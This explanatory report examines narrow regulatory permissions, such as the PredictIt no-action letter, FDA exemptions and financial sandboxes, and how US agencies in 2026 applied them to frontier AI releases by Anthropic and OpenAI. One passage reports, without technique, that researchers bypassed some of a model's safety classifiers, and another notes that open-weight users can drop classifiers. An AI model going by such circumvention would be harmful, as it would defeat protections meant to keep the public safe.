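# Narrow permission to operate as a tool for governing frontier AI deployment

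## What a narrow permission to operate is

In a narrow permission to operate, a public authority allows a named party, within stated limits on users, volume, purpose or time, to do something that the law otherwise forbids or may forbid. Regulators of finance, medicines and radio have issued such permissions for decades, often for activities that existing rules did not anticipate. In 2026 the US government began to use them for the most capable AI models.

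Agencies usually grant a narrow permission to operate because a law written for everyone can fit a particular case badly, and they may want to excuse a party whose plans serve the law's purpose anyway. This reason appears in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), a set of recommendations from the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure. But an agency that excuses some firms and not others may be biased, or appear to be.

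A complete permission has eight parts:

1. An underlying prohibition, or a real doubt about whether one applies. Otherwise there is nothing to permit.
2. A holder, meaning the company or institution that may rely on the permission.
3. A permitted activity, described closely enough that an outsider could tell when the holder has gone beyond it.
4. A cap on size, for example on users, money or territory.
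5. Conditions on how the holder carries out the activity, such as identity checks.
6. A reporting duty, so that the regulator learns what happens.
7. A duration. ACUS recommends that agencies announce one even when it is indefinite.
8. A way to change the permission or end it early.

Not every real permission has all eight.

### Three legal forms

The weakest form is the no-action letter, a written statement by agency staff that they will not recommend enforcement if the recipient keeps to stated facts and conditions. The letter does not change the law, so an illegal activity remains illegal, and the recipient has only an assurance about what those staff will do.

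The strength of that assurance depends on the agency. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures and swaps markets, sets out its rules in the regulation *Requests for exemptive, no-action and interpretative letters* (eCFR). A no-action letter commits only the division that issued it, so the Commission remains free to act, and only the named recipient may rely on the letter. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, sometimes let third parties in substantially similar circumstances rely on a letter, according to the SEC's guidance for investors, but they reserve the right to change their position. Companies still rely on these letters, which the lawyer Connor Raso likens to "an administrative handshake rather than a binding contract" in Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators*.

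A conditional exemption goes further by releasing the holder from a legal requirement for as long as the holder meets set conditions, so activity within its terms is lawful. At the CFTC it also binds the whole agency, so staff can grant one only where the Commission has the power to exempt and has delegated that power to them.

The SEC issued a large permission of this kind on September 17, 2026, for trading in tokenized stocks, which are listed shares in the form of blockchain entries. A venue that meets the conditions need not register as an exchange (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption for On-Chain Trading of Tokenized NMS Stocks*, 2026). The order limits how many stocks each venue may offer and how much of each stock may be traded there. A venue must publish its transactions and stop trading a stock when the main exchange does, and it may not lend traders money. The exemption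 expires after five years, and in the meantime the SEC intends to watch these markets and consider whether to write broader rules. Section 36(a)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act gives the SEC the power to grant the exemption (WilmerHale, *The Innovation Exemption Arrives*, 2026). The order is less narrow than most such permissions, and closer to a general rule, because the SEC did not choose a holder and any venue that qualifies may open after giving public notice. In medicine, the Food and Drug Administration's investigational exemption lets a sponsor ship an unapproved drug to doctors running a clinical trial.

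A capped-scope license limits the activity it permits by number of users, volume, value, area, purpose or time. Within that limit, the holder has the same standing as any other licensee. For example, an experimental license from the Federal Communications Commission lets its holder transmit on stated frequencies for testing, for a limited term.

| Instrument | Who issues it | What happens to the prohibition | Who can use it |
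|---|---|---|---|
| No-action letter | Agency staff | It stays in force; some officials undertake not to seek enforcement | The named recipient; at the SEC, sometimes others in a similar position |
| Conditional exemption | The agency, or staff with delegated power | It stops applying while the holder meets the conditions | A named party, or anyone who meets the terms |
| Capped-scope license | The licensing agency | The holder satisfies it, up to the cap | The named licensee |
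| Full license | The licensing agency | The holder satisfies it for the whole activity, under standing supervision | The named licensee |
| General rule | The agency, usually after public comment | It changes for everyone the rule covers | Everyone who fits, without applying |

ACUS says an agency that has approved many similar exemptions should consider the step in the last row, rewriting the regulation.

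The law separates these categories less clearly than the table does. The US *Administrative Procedure Act*, reproduced by the National Archives, counts almost any form of agency permission as a "license", including a statutory exemption. In *Clarke v. CFTC*, a federal appeals court relied on that broad definition to treat the no-action letter that allowed PredictIt as the equivalent of a license. By Raso's account, at least four other appeals courts have long taken the contrary view, so how firmly a no-action letter binds the agency that issued it is unsettled in the United States.

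### The PredictIt letter, clause by clause

In August 2014, Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand, asked the CFTC's Division of Market Oversight for permission to run a small online market, later named PredictIt, where Americans could bet on politics. Each contract paid $1 if a stated event happened and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents implied a chance of about 60%. The university modeled the market on the Iowa Electronic Markets, which the University of Iowa had run for research under no-action letters issued in 1992 and 1993.

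The division agreed on October 29. In a footnote to its reply, CFTC (2014), it said that staff believed the contracts could count as swaps, and that in general nobody may run a trading facility for swaps without registering it. The Commission had also set a recent precedent against such contracts in April 2012, when it barred Nadex, a commercial exchange, from listing contracts on that year's federal elections on the grounds that they involved gaming and were contrary to the public interest (CFTC, 2012).

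The University wrote most of its own terms, because CFTC staff granted relief based on its representations. *CFTC Staff Pull Longstanding No-Action Relief for Event Market PredictIT* (Kumar, Agbre and Calabro, 2022) condenses these to nine, and CFTC (2023) lists the same nine. The request and the reply give reasons for some of these terms. For the rest, the risk each one addresses is inferred from the wording.

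The market had to be not-for-profit and serve only academic and research purposes. Three professors and one administrator were to oversee it without pay. Staff cited the academic purpose and the unpaid operators when they concluded that an unregistered market would not be contrary to the public interest. Staff were probably worried about a commercial exchange calling itself research to escape registration, run by people who earn more when customers bet more. Two other clauses suggest the same concern. Fees could cover only identity checks, compliance and basic running costs, and there could be no brokers or commissions, so no middleman had a reason to encourage more trading.

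Under the two caps, no more than 5,000 people could trade any one contract, and no one could put more than $850 into it. Here staff did state the risk, writing that at such low levels the contracts lacked the potential of Nadex's much larger ones to compromise the integrity of elections. A person with $850 riding on a result has much less motive to interfere with it than a person with a fortune at stake. The $850 cap also limited what a trader could lose on a single contract.

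Together, the caps allowed at most $4.25 million in a contract, compared with $1 million under Iowa's limits of 2,000 traders and $500 each. The University defended the $850 cap as Iowa's old figure adjusted for inflation, since $500 in 1992 had the buying power of $844.99 in 2014. After that adjustment, the increase came almost entirely from allowing more traders.

The University argued that low caps carry a risk of their own. In a thinly traded contract one person can move the price, so a limit that keeps a market small can also make it easier to distort. And both caps applied contract by contract. No clause put a number on how many political contracts PredictIt could list, so the platform as a whole had no fixed ceiling. (The CFTC removed the trader limit and raised the money limit in July 2025.)

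**Identity checks.** An outside company, Aristotle International, was to verify each trader's age and identity. According to the Victoria University of Wellington (2014) request, the checks were meant to reduce fraud, market manipulation, use by minors, and excessive deposits by people with several accounts. The other caps depend on these checks, because without them a trader could exceed the $850 per-person limit by opening more accounts.

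**Subject matter.** PredictIt could offer political contracts on presidential nominations and elections, vice-presidential nominees and control of Congress, and economic contracts on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The economic contracts were open only to students, faculty and staff of participating universities. PredictIt could list at most five of them at a time, and none could compete with a contract on a regulated exchange. This last restriction presumably kept an unregistered market from competing with exchanges that had paid the costs of registration. The University also promised to list no contracts on terrorism, assassination or war, where a winning bet could reward the violence.

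**Advertising.** Iowa's operators did not advertise. PredictIt could advertise in outlets likely to reach people interested in its subjects, if every advertisement disclosed that the market was unregulated, experimental and academic. The danger was that ordinary investors would mistake it for a supervised exchange, and the University promised not to aim its promotion at the general retail public.

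**Reporting, duration and ending.** Two of the eight parts were weak or absent. The letter had no expiry date and set no schedule of reports. CFTC regulations require a recipient to tell staff promptly about any material change in the facts, but this relies on the recipient to report its own departures. Staff could easily audit a trader count, but they had arranged no regular flow of information for judging whether the market still served "academic purposes". They kept a broad power to modify, suspend or terminate the relief at their discretion, and used it to withdraw the relief in August 2022.

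### Frontier models and how people reach them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Permissions for such models mostly concern deployment, which is when a developer makes a model available to others. A developer can deploy a model in two main ways, and the choice determines how much a permission can control.

With a hosted service, the model stays on computers run by the developer or a cloud company, and users send it requests over the internet. The operator can therefore count its users, refuse an account, keep records and cut off access. A developer can instead release the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights of an "open-weight" model can run it on their own hardware, alter it and pass copies on, and the developer cannot recall those copies. Terms like PredictIt's make sense for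 a hosted service but have almost no effect on an open-weight model once it is released, so a permission for an open-weight model can govern little beyond the decision to release it.

Operators of hosted services often add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests or answers, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. It works roughly like PredictIt's subject-matter clause, keeping use within the permitted area. A stricter setting misses less dangerous work but blocks more harmless work. Someone running downloaded weights can leave the classifier out.

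A trusted partner is an organization approved to use a model that is withheld from the public, such as a security company that looks for flaws in widely used software. A list of trusted partners combines a cap on the number of partners with an identity check. PredictIt's limits on the number of traders and on each trader's stake fixed the most money that could be at stake in a contract. A cap on partners doesn't limit harm in the same way, because one approved organization can send a model millions of automated requests, and a single request might do the harm. To bound the risk, a permission for a frontier model has to limit what partners do with the model as well as how many there are.

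### The question of total risk

The terms described so far apply only to the holder and its customers. PredictIt's letter, for example, did not govern what the 5,001st person who wanted to trade a contract did instead. That person may have given up, or may have opened an account with an offshore bookmaker that had no limits.

The leakage rate is the share of restricted activity that continues elsewhere. Suppose a cap turns away 1,000 users who pose equal risk. A share *L* of them go to another provider, where each poses *k* times the risk they would have posed with the permission holder. Compared with letting all 1,000 in, the cap reduces total risk only if *L* × *k* is less than 1. If half of them go to a provider where they pose three times the risk, the product is 1.5, so the cap increases total risk even though it reduces risk from the holder's own service.

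The effect of a narrow permission also depends on what it replaces. Compared with an open market, it excludes people. Compared with a complete ban, it admits some people, a few of whom might otherwise have used an illegal service. In either case, the regulator knows a lot about the permission holder and little about everyone else, so it is unclear whether narrow permissions reduce the total risk or only the part the regulator can see.

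## How the US government used narrow permissions for frontier models in 2026

The US permissions of 2026 grew out of a limit that the AI developer Anthropic had set for itself. In early April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software. Attackers can use that ability to break into software that defenders would use it to repair, so Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing.

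According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the program began with eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, which were to use Mythos Preview for defensive security work. Over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also joined. No law stopped Anthropic from selling the model to anyone, so the program lacked the underlying prohibition that a permission requires. In other respects Anthropic was already doing a regulator's work, since it picked the users and set the conditions of entry. The same month, OpenAI limited access to its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, through a tiered vetting program. Federal agencies that wanted access went through the same vetting as commercial customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

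The government first tried to influence Anthropic's cap on Mythos access in late April, when the White House told the company that it disagreed with a plan to add about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials reportedly worried about security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more customers. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson replied that computing power was not a constraint and that talks about adding organizations were under way.

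Officials apparently dropped their objection, since Anthropic said it had worked with the US government and others for several weeks before expanding the project. On June 2, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organizations based in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, put the total in early June at about 200 firms.

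### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the same day. Its third section, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to do two things. They had to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattack and defense, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

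- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered one;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get the model early.

The order places the 30 days before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no interval between the partners' early access and a public launch, so a developer could comply with the order and release the model to everyone soon after its partners had it.

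The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This is weaker than a ban on licensing because it covers only what that section authorizes. A later clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, such as the Commerce Department's power over exports.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed to other gaps. The order did not define "covered frontier model", and a voluntary review can miss risks if a major developer declines to take part or the review is too short.

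### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the June 12 letter

On June 9 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had safety classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they flagged a request, an older and weaker model answered it. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Claude Mythos 5 had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and only Glasswing partners could use it. For both versions, Anthropic required business customers to let it keep their traffic for 30 days so it could look for misuse spread over many requests.

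According to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before the release and received approval to deploy it. If so, the approval gave Anthropic little protection, because three days after the launch Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent it an is-informed letter, a notice telling one company that it now needs a license to export a named item.

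Lutnick ordered Anthropic to apply for an individually validated license before it exported either model or transferred it to a foreign national, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement applied "until further notice" (quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). It covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's employees in the United States. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, and Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*.

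The trigger was a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much the bypass mattered. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called it narrow and said other public models could do the same work without any bypass. Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might get hold of the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers he relied on. The first, from a 2018 statute, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a license where an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence user. Lawyers dispute whether remote access to a model counts as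 an export.

Anthropic suspended both models for all users because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would not have satisfied the letter, which also covered foreign nationals inside the US, such as a French engineer working in Ohio. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to establish each user's citizenship before restoring access. Ordinary accounts don't record citizenship, and the order took effect immediately. PredictIt could enforce a cap on each trader because it had hired a company to check identities before trading began, but Anthropic had never built an identity check of the kind its limit required.

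Some observers thought the government intended the total shutdown. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone and knew that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it entirely. The best evidence is that an official told Axios the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The same official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which is a reason to block American users as well as foreign ones. However, this account comes from one unnamed official, and the letter itself was about foreign access.

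In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. He testified that the bureau had acted on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that the bureau does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments to impose a license requirement through an is-informed letter, although those departments review the license applications.

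### The June 26 exemption and the June 30 withdrawal

Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick granted a narrow permission in the full sense. His letter lifted the license requirement for Mythos 5 for the organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Of the three legal forms, this is closest to a conditional exemption with a list attached.

The list solved the problem that had caused the shutdown. Anthropic now had to know which organization each account belonged to, which it already recorded for Glasswing, instead of the nationality of each user.

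More than 100 US institutions were on the list, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, gives the same figure. Anthropic gave no number but described a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The list was much shorter than Glasswing's roster of about 200 firms and excluded the program's foreign partners. Semafor had earlier reported American concern that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider.

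Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the license requirement if circumstances changed, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The letter recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but included no details. It set no expiry date, and the remaining restrictions stayed in force until further notice, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

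For a few days, approved organizations could use the version with fewer safeguards, while Fable 5, which had more, remained unavailable to everyone. This makes sense if officials trusted user vetting more than the classifiers. It also fits the history, since the bypass that alarmed them was of Fable 5.

Anthropic spent the two weeks after the shutdown working on those classifiers with the government. It trained a new one that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards.

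On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three commitments that he cited:

1. Anthropic would proactively detect and address security risks.
2. It would cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
3. It would report malicious activity to the government.

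Lutnick said the department could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that the department had also revised its estimate of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Fable 5 returned on July 1 after a 19-day absence.

Anthropic published a list of promises that goes further than the three items in Lutnick's letter. It would give designated government partners early access to important new models and their safeguards, with its engineers on hand during the tests. It would quickly notify officials of significant ways around the safeguards, and share its reports on misuse before publishing them. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, and help in writing a voluntary standard for the industry. These promises are hard to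 audit. For example, Anthropic set no minimum period for the early access and did not say who decides whether a model is important enough to qualify.

After June 30 the prohibition was gone, so formally no permission was needed. In practice, the commitments worked like the conditions of a permission, because breaking them could bring the prohibition back.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

In the same weeks, two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's office and the science-policy office, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners. They made the request without a letter, after OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its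 release.

OpenAI complied on June 26, the day of Lutnick's exemption for Mythos 5. It opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) also reports 20, citing launch details that OpenAI shared with employees. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that those companies got all three sizes of the model (Sol, Terra and Luna) and versions with relaxed safeguards.

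Accounts differ on who chose the customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Altman's version is probably closer to what happened, because he was describing the procedure to the people who had to carry it out, and the government would not have needed to approve each customer if OpenAI had merely been sharing a list.

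OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. The company accepted the limit as the quickest way to a broad release while the administration worked out a repeatable procedure.

CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI set the public launch for July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. A White House official disputed that account in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the company and pointed to the disclaimer in Executive Order 14409.

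The official had a point legally, since no published order stopped OpenAI from launching on June 26. But the Commerce Department had just shown, with Anthropic, that it could create a prohibition in an afternoon. A company may seek permission when it is unsure whether an activity will soon become illegal, much as it may when it is unsure about existing law. In his July testimony, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

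### The terms compared

| Arrangement | Holder | Permitted users | Cap | Conditions | Stated end | Who could revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, from April | Partner organizations, on Anthropic's terms | Selected builders and maintainers of important software | About 50 organizations, then about 200 | Defensive security work; Anthropic's security requirements | None | Anthropic |
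| Mythos 5 exemption, June 26 | Anthropic | Listed organizations and their foreign employees; Anthropic's foreign employees | More than 100 US institutions | Cooperation on protocols, standards and releases | None | The Commerce Secretary, at any time |
| Withdrawal of controls, June 30 | Anthropic | Anyone Anthropic chose to serve | None set by the government | Three commitments on risks, protocols and reporting | None | The Commerce Department, by reimposing controls |
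| GPT-5.6 preview, June 26 | OpenAI | Companies with government approval | Around 20 companies | Further testing during the preview | "Coming weeks"; public launch set for July 9 | Unclear, since no formal order existed |

None of these caps limited how much an approved organization could do with a model. To limit that, the arrangements relied on vetting, monitoring and, for some versions, classifiers.

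Only the June 12 license requirement and its exemptions had the force of law, and the whole episode lasted 18 days. Anthropic chose the Glasswing cap, Fable 5's original classifiers and the 30-day data retention. The improved classifier was only partly voluntary, because Anthropic built it while under a shutdown it wanted to end.

The remaining limits began as government requests. Anthropic refused to pause its release and then received an order, while OpenAI agreed to a limited preview and did not receive one. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its limit as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, treats the export controls as an implicit threat to every later developer. Two cases are weak evidence of how much this threat mattered, especially since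 the administration was already feuding with Anthropic over military uses of its models. But the government was clearly behind the cap on GPT-5.6. Altman said publicly that OpenAI had been planning an open launch, although Axios reported that the company knew it might have to stagger the release.

This difference matters for judging what the government's limits achieved, because each one has to be compared with what the company would have done anyway:

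- **Fable 5** went from open to the public to closed to everyone.
- **GPT-5.6** went from a planned public launch to around 20 companies.
- **Mythos 5** was never going to the public. The government's list cut an existing group of about 200 roughly in half, after two weeks in which nobody had access.

### The unpublished framework and later models

The White House said it had met the August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By September, large AI companies had read the framework, but officials had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. A coalition of left- and right-leaning groups asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

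In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) listed basic facts about the government's AI testing framework that outsiders still did not know, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But in early November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

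The secrecy makes these permissions harder to study than PredictIt's. Anyone could read the CFTC's letter, see its limits and ask for similar terms. A small developer that wants to know what would satisfy the government in 2026 can look at Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements, but those were improvised before the framework existed.

On September 1, Anthropic again split its release, making Claude Fable 5.1 available to everyone and limiting Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. It also loosened the public version's safeguards, which it said would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% less often on cybersecurity. The strictness of Fable 5's classifiers had been central to the dispute with the Commerce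 Department in June. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether a change like this now needs anyone's agreement.

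## The case that narrow permissions contain risk while regulators learn

A regulator often has to decide about a new product before anyone knows how dangerous it is. If it allows unlimited use, many people may be hurt before it learns much. If it bans the product, it learns nothing from experience, because nobody uses it. Supporters of narrow permissions want a small, supervised release instead, and they make four claims for it:

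- The number of people exposed grows only as the evidence grows.
- Mistakes stay small because they happen while few people are using the product.
- Defenders can get a new tool before attackers do.
- A company that wants access will accept monitoring that it would otherwise resist.

The first two claims rest on simple arithmetic. Expected harm is roughly the number of users (*N*) times the chance that any one of them leads to harm (*p*) times the size of that harm (*h*). At the start, a regulator knows little about *p* or *h*, but it can set *N*. If it keeps *N* low until it has estimates of *p* and *h*, it can then raise *N* with little risk of unexpected harm.

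### Who makes the case

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has done more than any other regulator to spread the idea. Since 2016 it has let selected firms test new financial products on a limited set of customers. For similar reasons, the SEC plans to watch tokenized-stock markets under a five-year exemption before it considers broader rules.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gave an early and detailed version of this case for AI. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several universities contributed to it, though not every author endorsed every claim. The paper discussed requiring a government license to deploy a frontier model widely. A developer would keep the license only while it met safety standards. The paper compared this to medicines, which companies can sell only after proper testing. A risk assessment would determine whether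 a developer could release a model freely, with safeguards or not at all, and the developer would repeat it when important new information appeared.

This proposal was for a full license, but it followed the same logic of requiring evidence before exposure. The group thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI, and warned that governments could do damage by regulating too early. They quote Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, who was less hesitant: "I think we need a licensing regime".

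AI companies support narrow permissions more readily when they set the limits themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos. OpenAI accepted the government's limit on GPT-5.6 only as a stopgap.

### The investigational new drug exemption

The best precedent is how the United States tests medicines. A company normally can't ship a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, and the FDA won't approve it without evidence from patients. The investigational new drug exemption (IND) lets a sponsor (the company or institution responsible for a trial) gather that evidence by shipping the unapproved drug for research only. The rules are in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987).

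The sponsor applies with the results of laboratory and animal tests, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the coming year, including an estimate of how many patients will take the drug. It also submits a protocol for each study that states who may take part, how much of the drug they will take and for how long, and how doctors will watch for harm. Separately, an ethics committee at the research institution must approve each study.

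The exemption takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects, so a sponsor doesn't need a letter of approval. The FDA objects by issuing a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed study or suspends an ongoing one. It may do this if, for example, the study would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, the doctors aren't qualified, or the application has too little information to judge the risk. It may also put later and larger studies on hold if their design is clearly too weak to answer the research question.

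The FDA can order a hold by telephone, and it takes effect at once. The sponsor may not give the drug to anyone new, and patients already taking it should stop unless the FDA decides that stopping would be less safe than continuing. When the FDA wrote these rules, one commenter wanted most holds to wait until the sponsor had used up its appeals. The agency replied in *New Drug Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 3* that its reviewers had little time to decide whether a study should start or continue.

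A hold also reverses the default. Before a hold, a sponsor can go ahead if the FDA doesn't respond within 30 days, but afterward it must wait for permission, even if the FDA misses its 30-day deadline for answering the sponsor's complete response.

Testing usually goes through three phases, which can overlap:

| Phase | Typical number of people | What the sponsor wants to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 | How the body handles the drug, and what side effects appear as the dose rises |
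| 2 | Up to several hundred | Whether the drug works for a particular condition, and its common short-term side effects |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks overall |

Exposure can therefore grow about a hundredfold before the drug goes on sale. But the FDA does not issue a new permission at each step. A sponsor can begin a further study once it has sent the FDA the protocol and the ethics committee has approved it. To raise the dose or significantly increase the number of people in a study, the sponsor must first submit the change to the FDA and get the committee's approval. Before phase 3, it can also ask for a meeting at which FDA staff consider whether it is safe to proceed. The FDA thus controls growth mainly through its power to stop a study, which works only if the FDA learns of safety problems quickly.

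The reporting duties are strict for this reason. A sponsor has seven calendar days to tell the FDA about an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused. It has 15 days to report other serious and unexpected reactions, and it must warn every doctor running a trial of the drug. Each year it reports how many people entered and left each study, and lists everyone who died. PredictIt's letter, by comparison, set no reporting schedule.

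The rules also give sponsors a reason to leave the limited stage. A sponsor may not sell the drug commercially or promote it as safe and effective. If the FDA lets a sponsor charge patients, the sponsor can generally recover only its direct costs. To earn a profit, it has to finish the trials and apply for full approval, so it has an interest in collecting good evidence. The reported terms of the 2026 AI arrangements include no ban on profit, so a developer could earn money from a restricted release for as long as it lasted.

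### The humanitarian device exemption

A second FDA program, the humanitarian device exemption, covers medical devices that treat rare conditions. Congress created it in 1990 because a manufacturer of such a device may never find enough patients for a conventional trial. According to FDA's *Humanitarian Device Exemption*, a device qualifies if it is for a condition that affects no more than 8,000 people in the United States each year. This threshold doesn't limit how many of those people may receive the device.

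A second number is closer to a cap, but it limits only how many devices a manufacturer may sell at a profit each year. A manufacturer may make a profit if its device is labeled for children, or if it treats an adult condition that children don't get or get too rarely for a children's version to be practicable. The FDA sets the quota by multiplying 8,000 by the number of devices one patient needs in a year, so a treatment that uses two devices has a quota of 16,000. After reaching the quota, the manufacturer can keep selling that year, but not at a profit.

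The FDA accepts weaker evidence in return for the narrow purpose. The FDA's *Getting a Humanitarian Use Device to Market* explains that the manufacturer must show that the device's probable benefit outweighs its risk, but doesn't have to prove that it works. No comparable device may be on the market through the ordinary route. Only facilities with an ethics committee may use the device, and its label must state that its effectiveness has not been demonstrated.

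The program is a good example of containment but a weaker one of learning. Exposure stays low because the condition is rare, but the program has no phases that expand exposure as evidence arrives. In a 2016 law, Congress raised the threshold for every device at once, from fewer than 4,000 people to the current 8,000, according to FDA's *Humanitarian Use Device (HUD) Designation Program*.

### Regulatory sandboxes in finance

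A regulatory sandbox is a program in which selected firms test a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Mark Walport, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, based the idea on clinical trials, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025).

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. It accepts firms that need its help and whose product is a genuine innovation that would benefit UK consumers, and it gives each firm a case officer. The firm then tests its product on a limited number of customers for six months, reports regularly to the FCA, and submits a final report when it leaves. Many firms then apply for full authorization.

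The best-known evidence on results comes from *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), which examined UK financial technology firms from 2014 to mid-2019. The FCA had admitted 118 firms in five groups. Since firms that get into a sandbox may be better than those that don't, the study compared firms that had already entered with firms that would enter later. Capital raised rose by about 15%, or roughly $700,000, over the two years after entry. Comparing sandbox firms with similar firms that never entered gave almost the same result. A firm's chance of raising any money rose by 50%.

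Most of the extra money came in the first two quarters after entry, which is about how long a test lasts. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that investors treated admission as a certificate of quality. If so, investors were responding more to the FCA's decision to admit a firm than to anything the test had revealed. Drug regulators try to prevent this kind of inference by barring sponsors from using an IND to advertise a drug. The sandbox's case officers also seemed to help, since firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed that help less.

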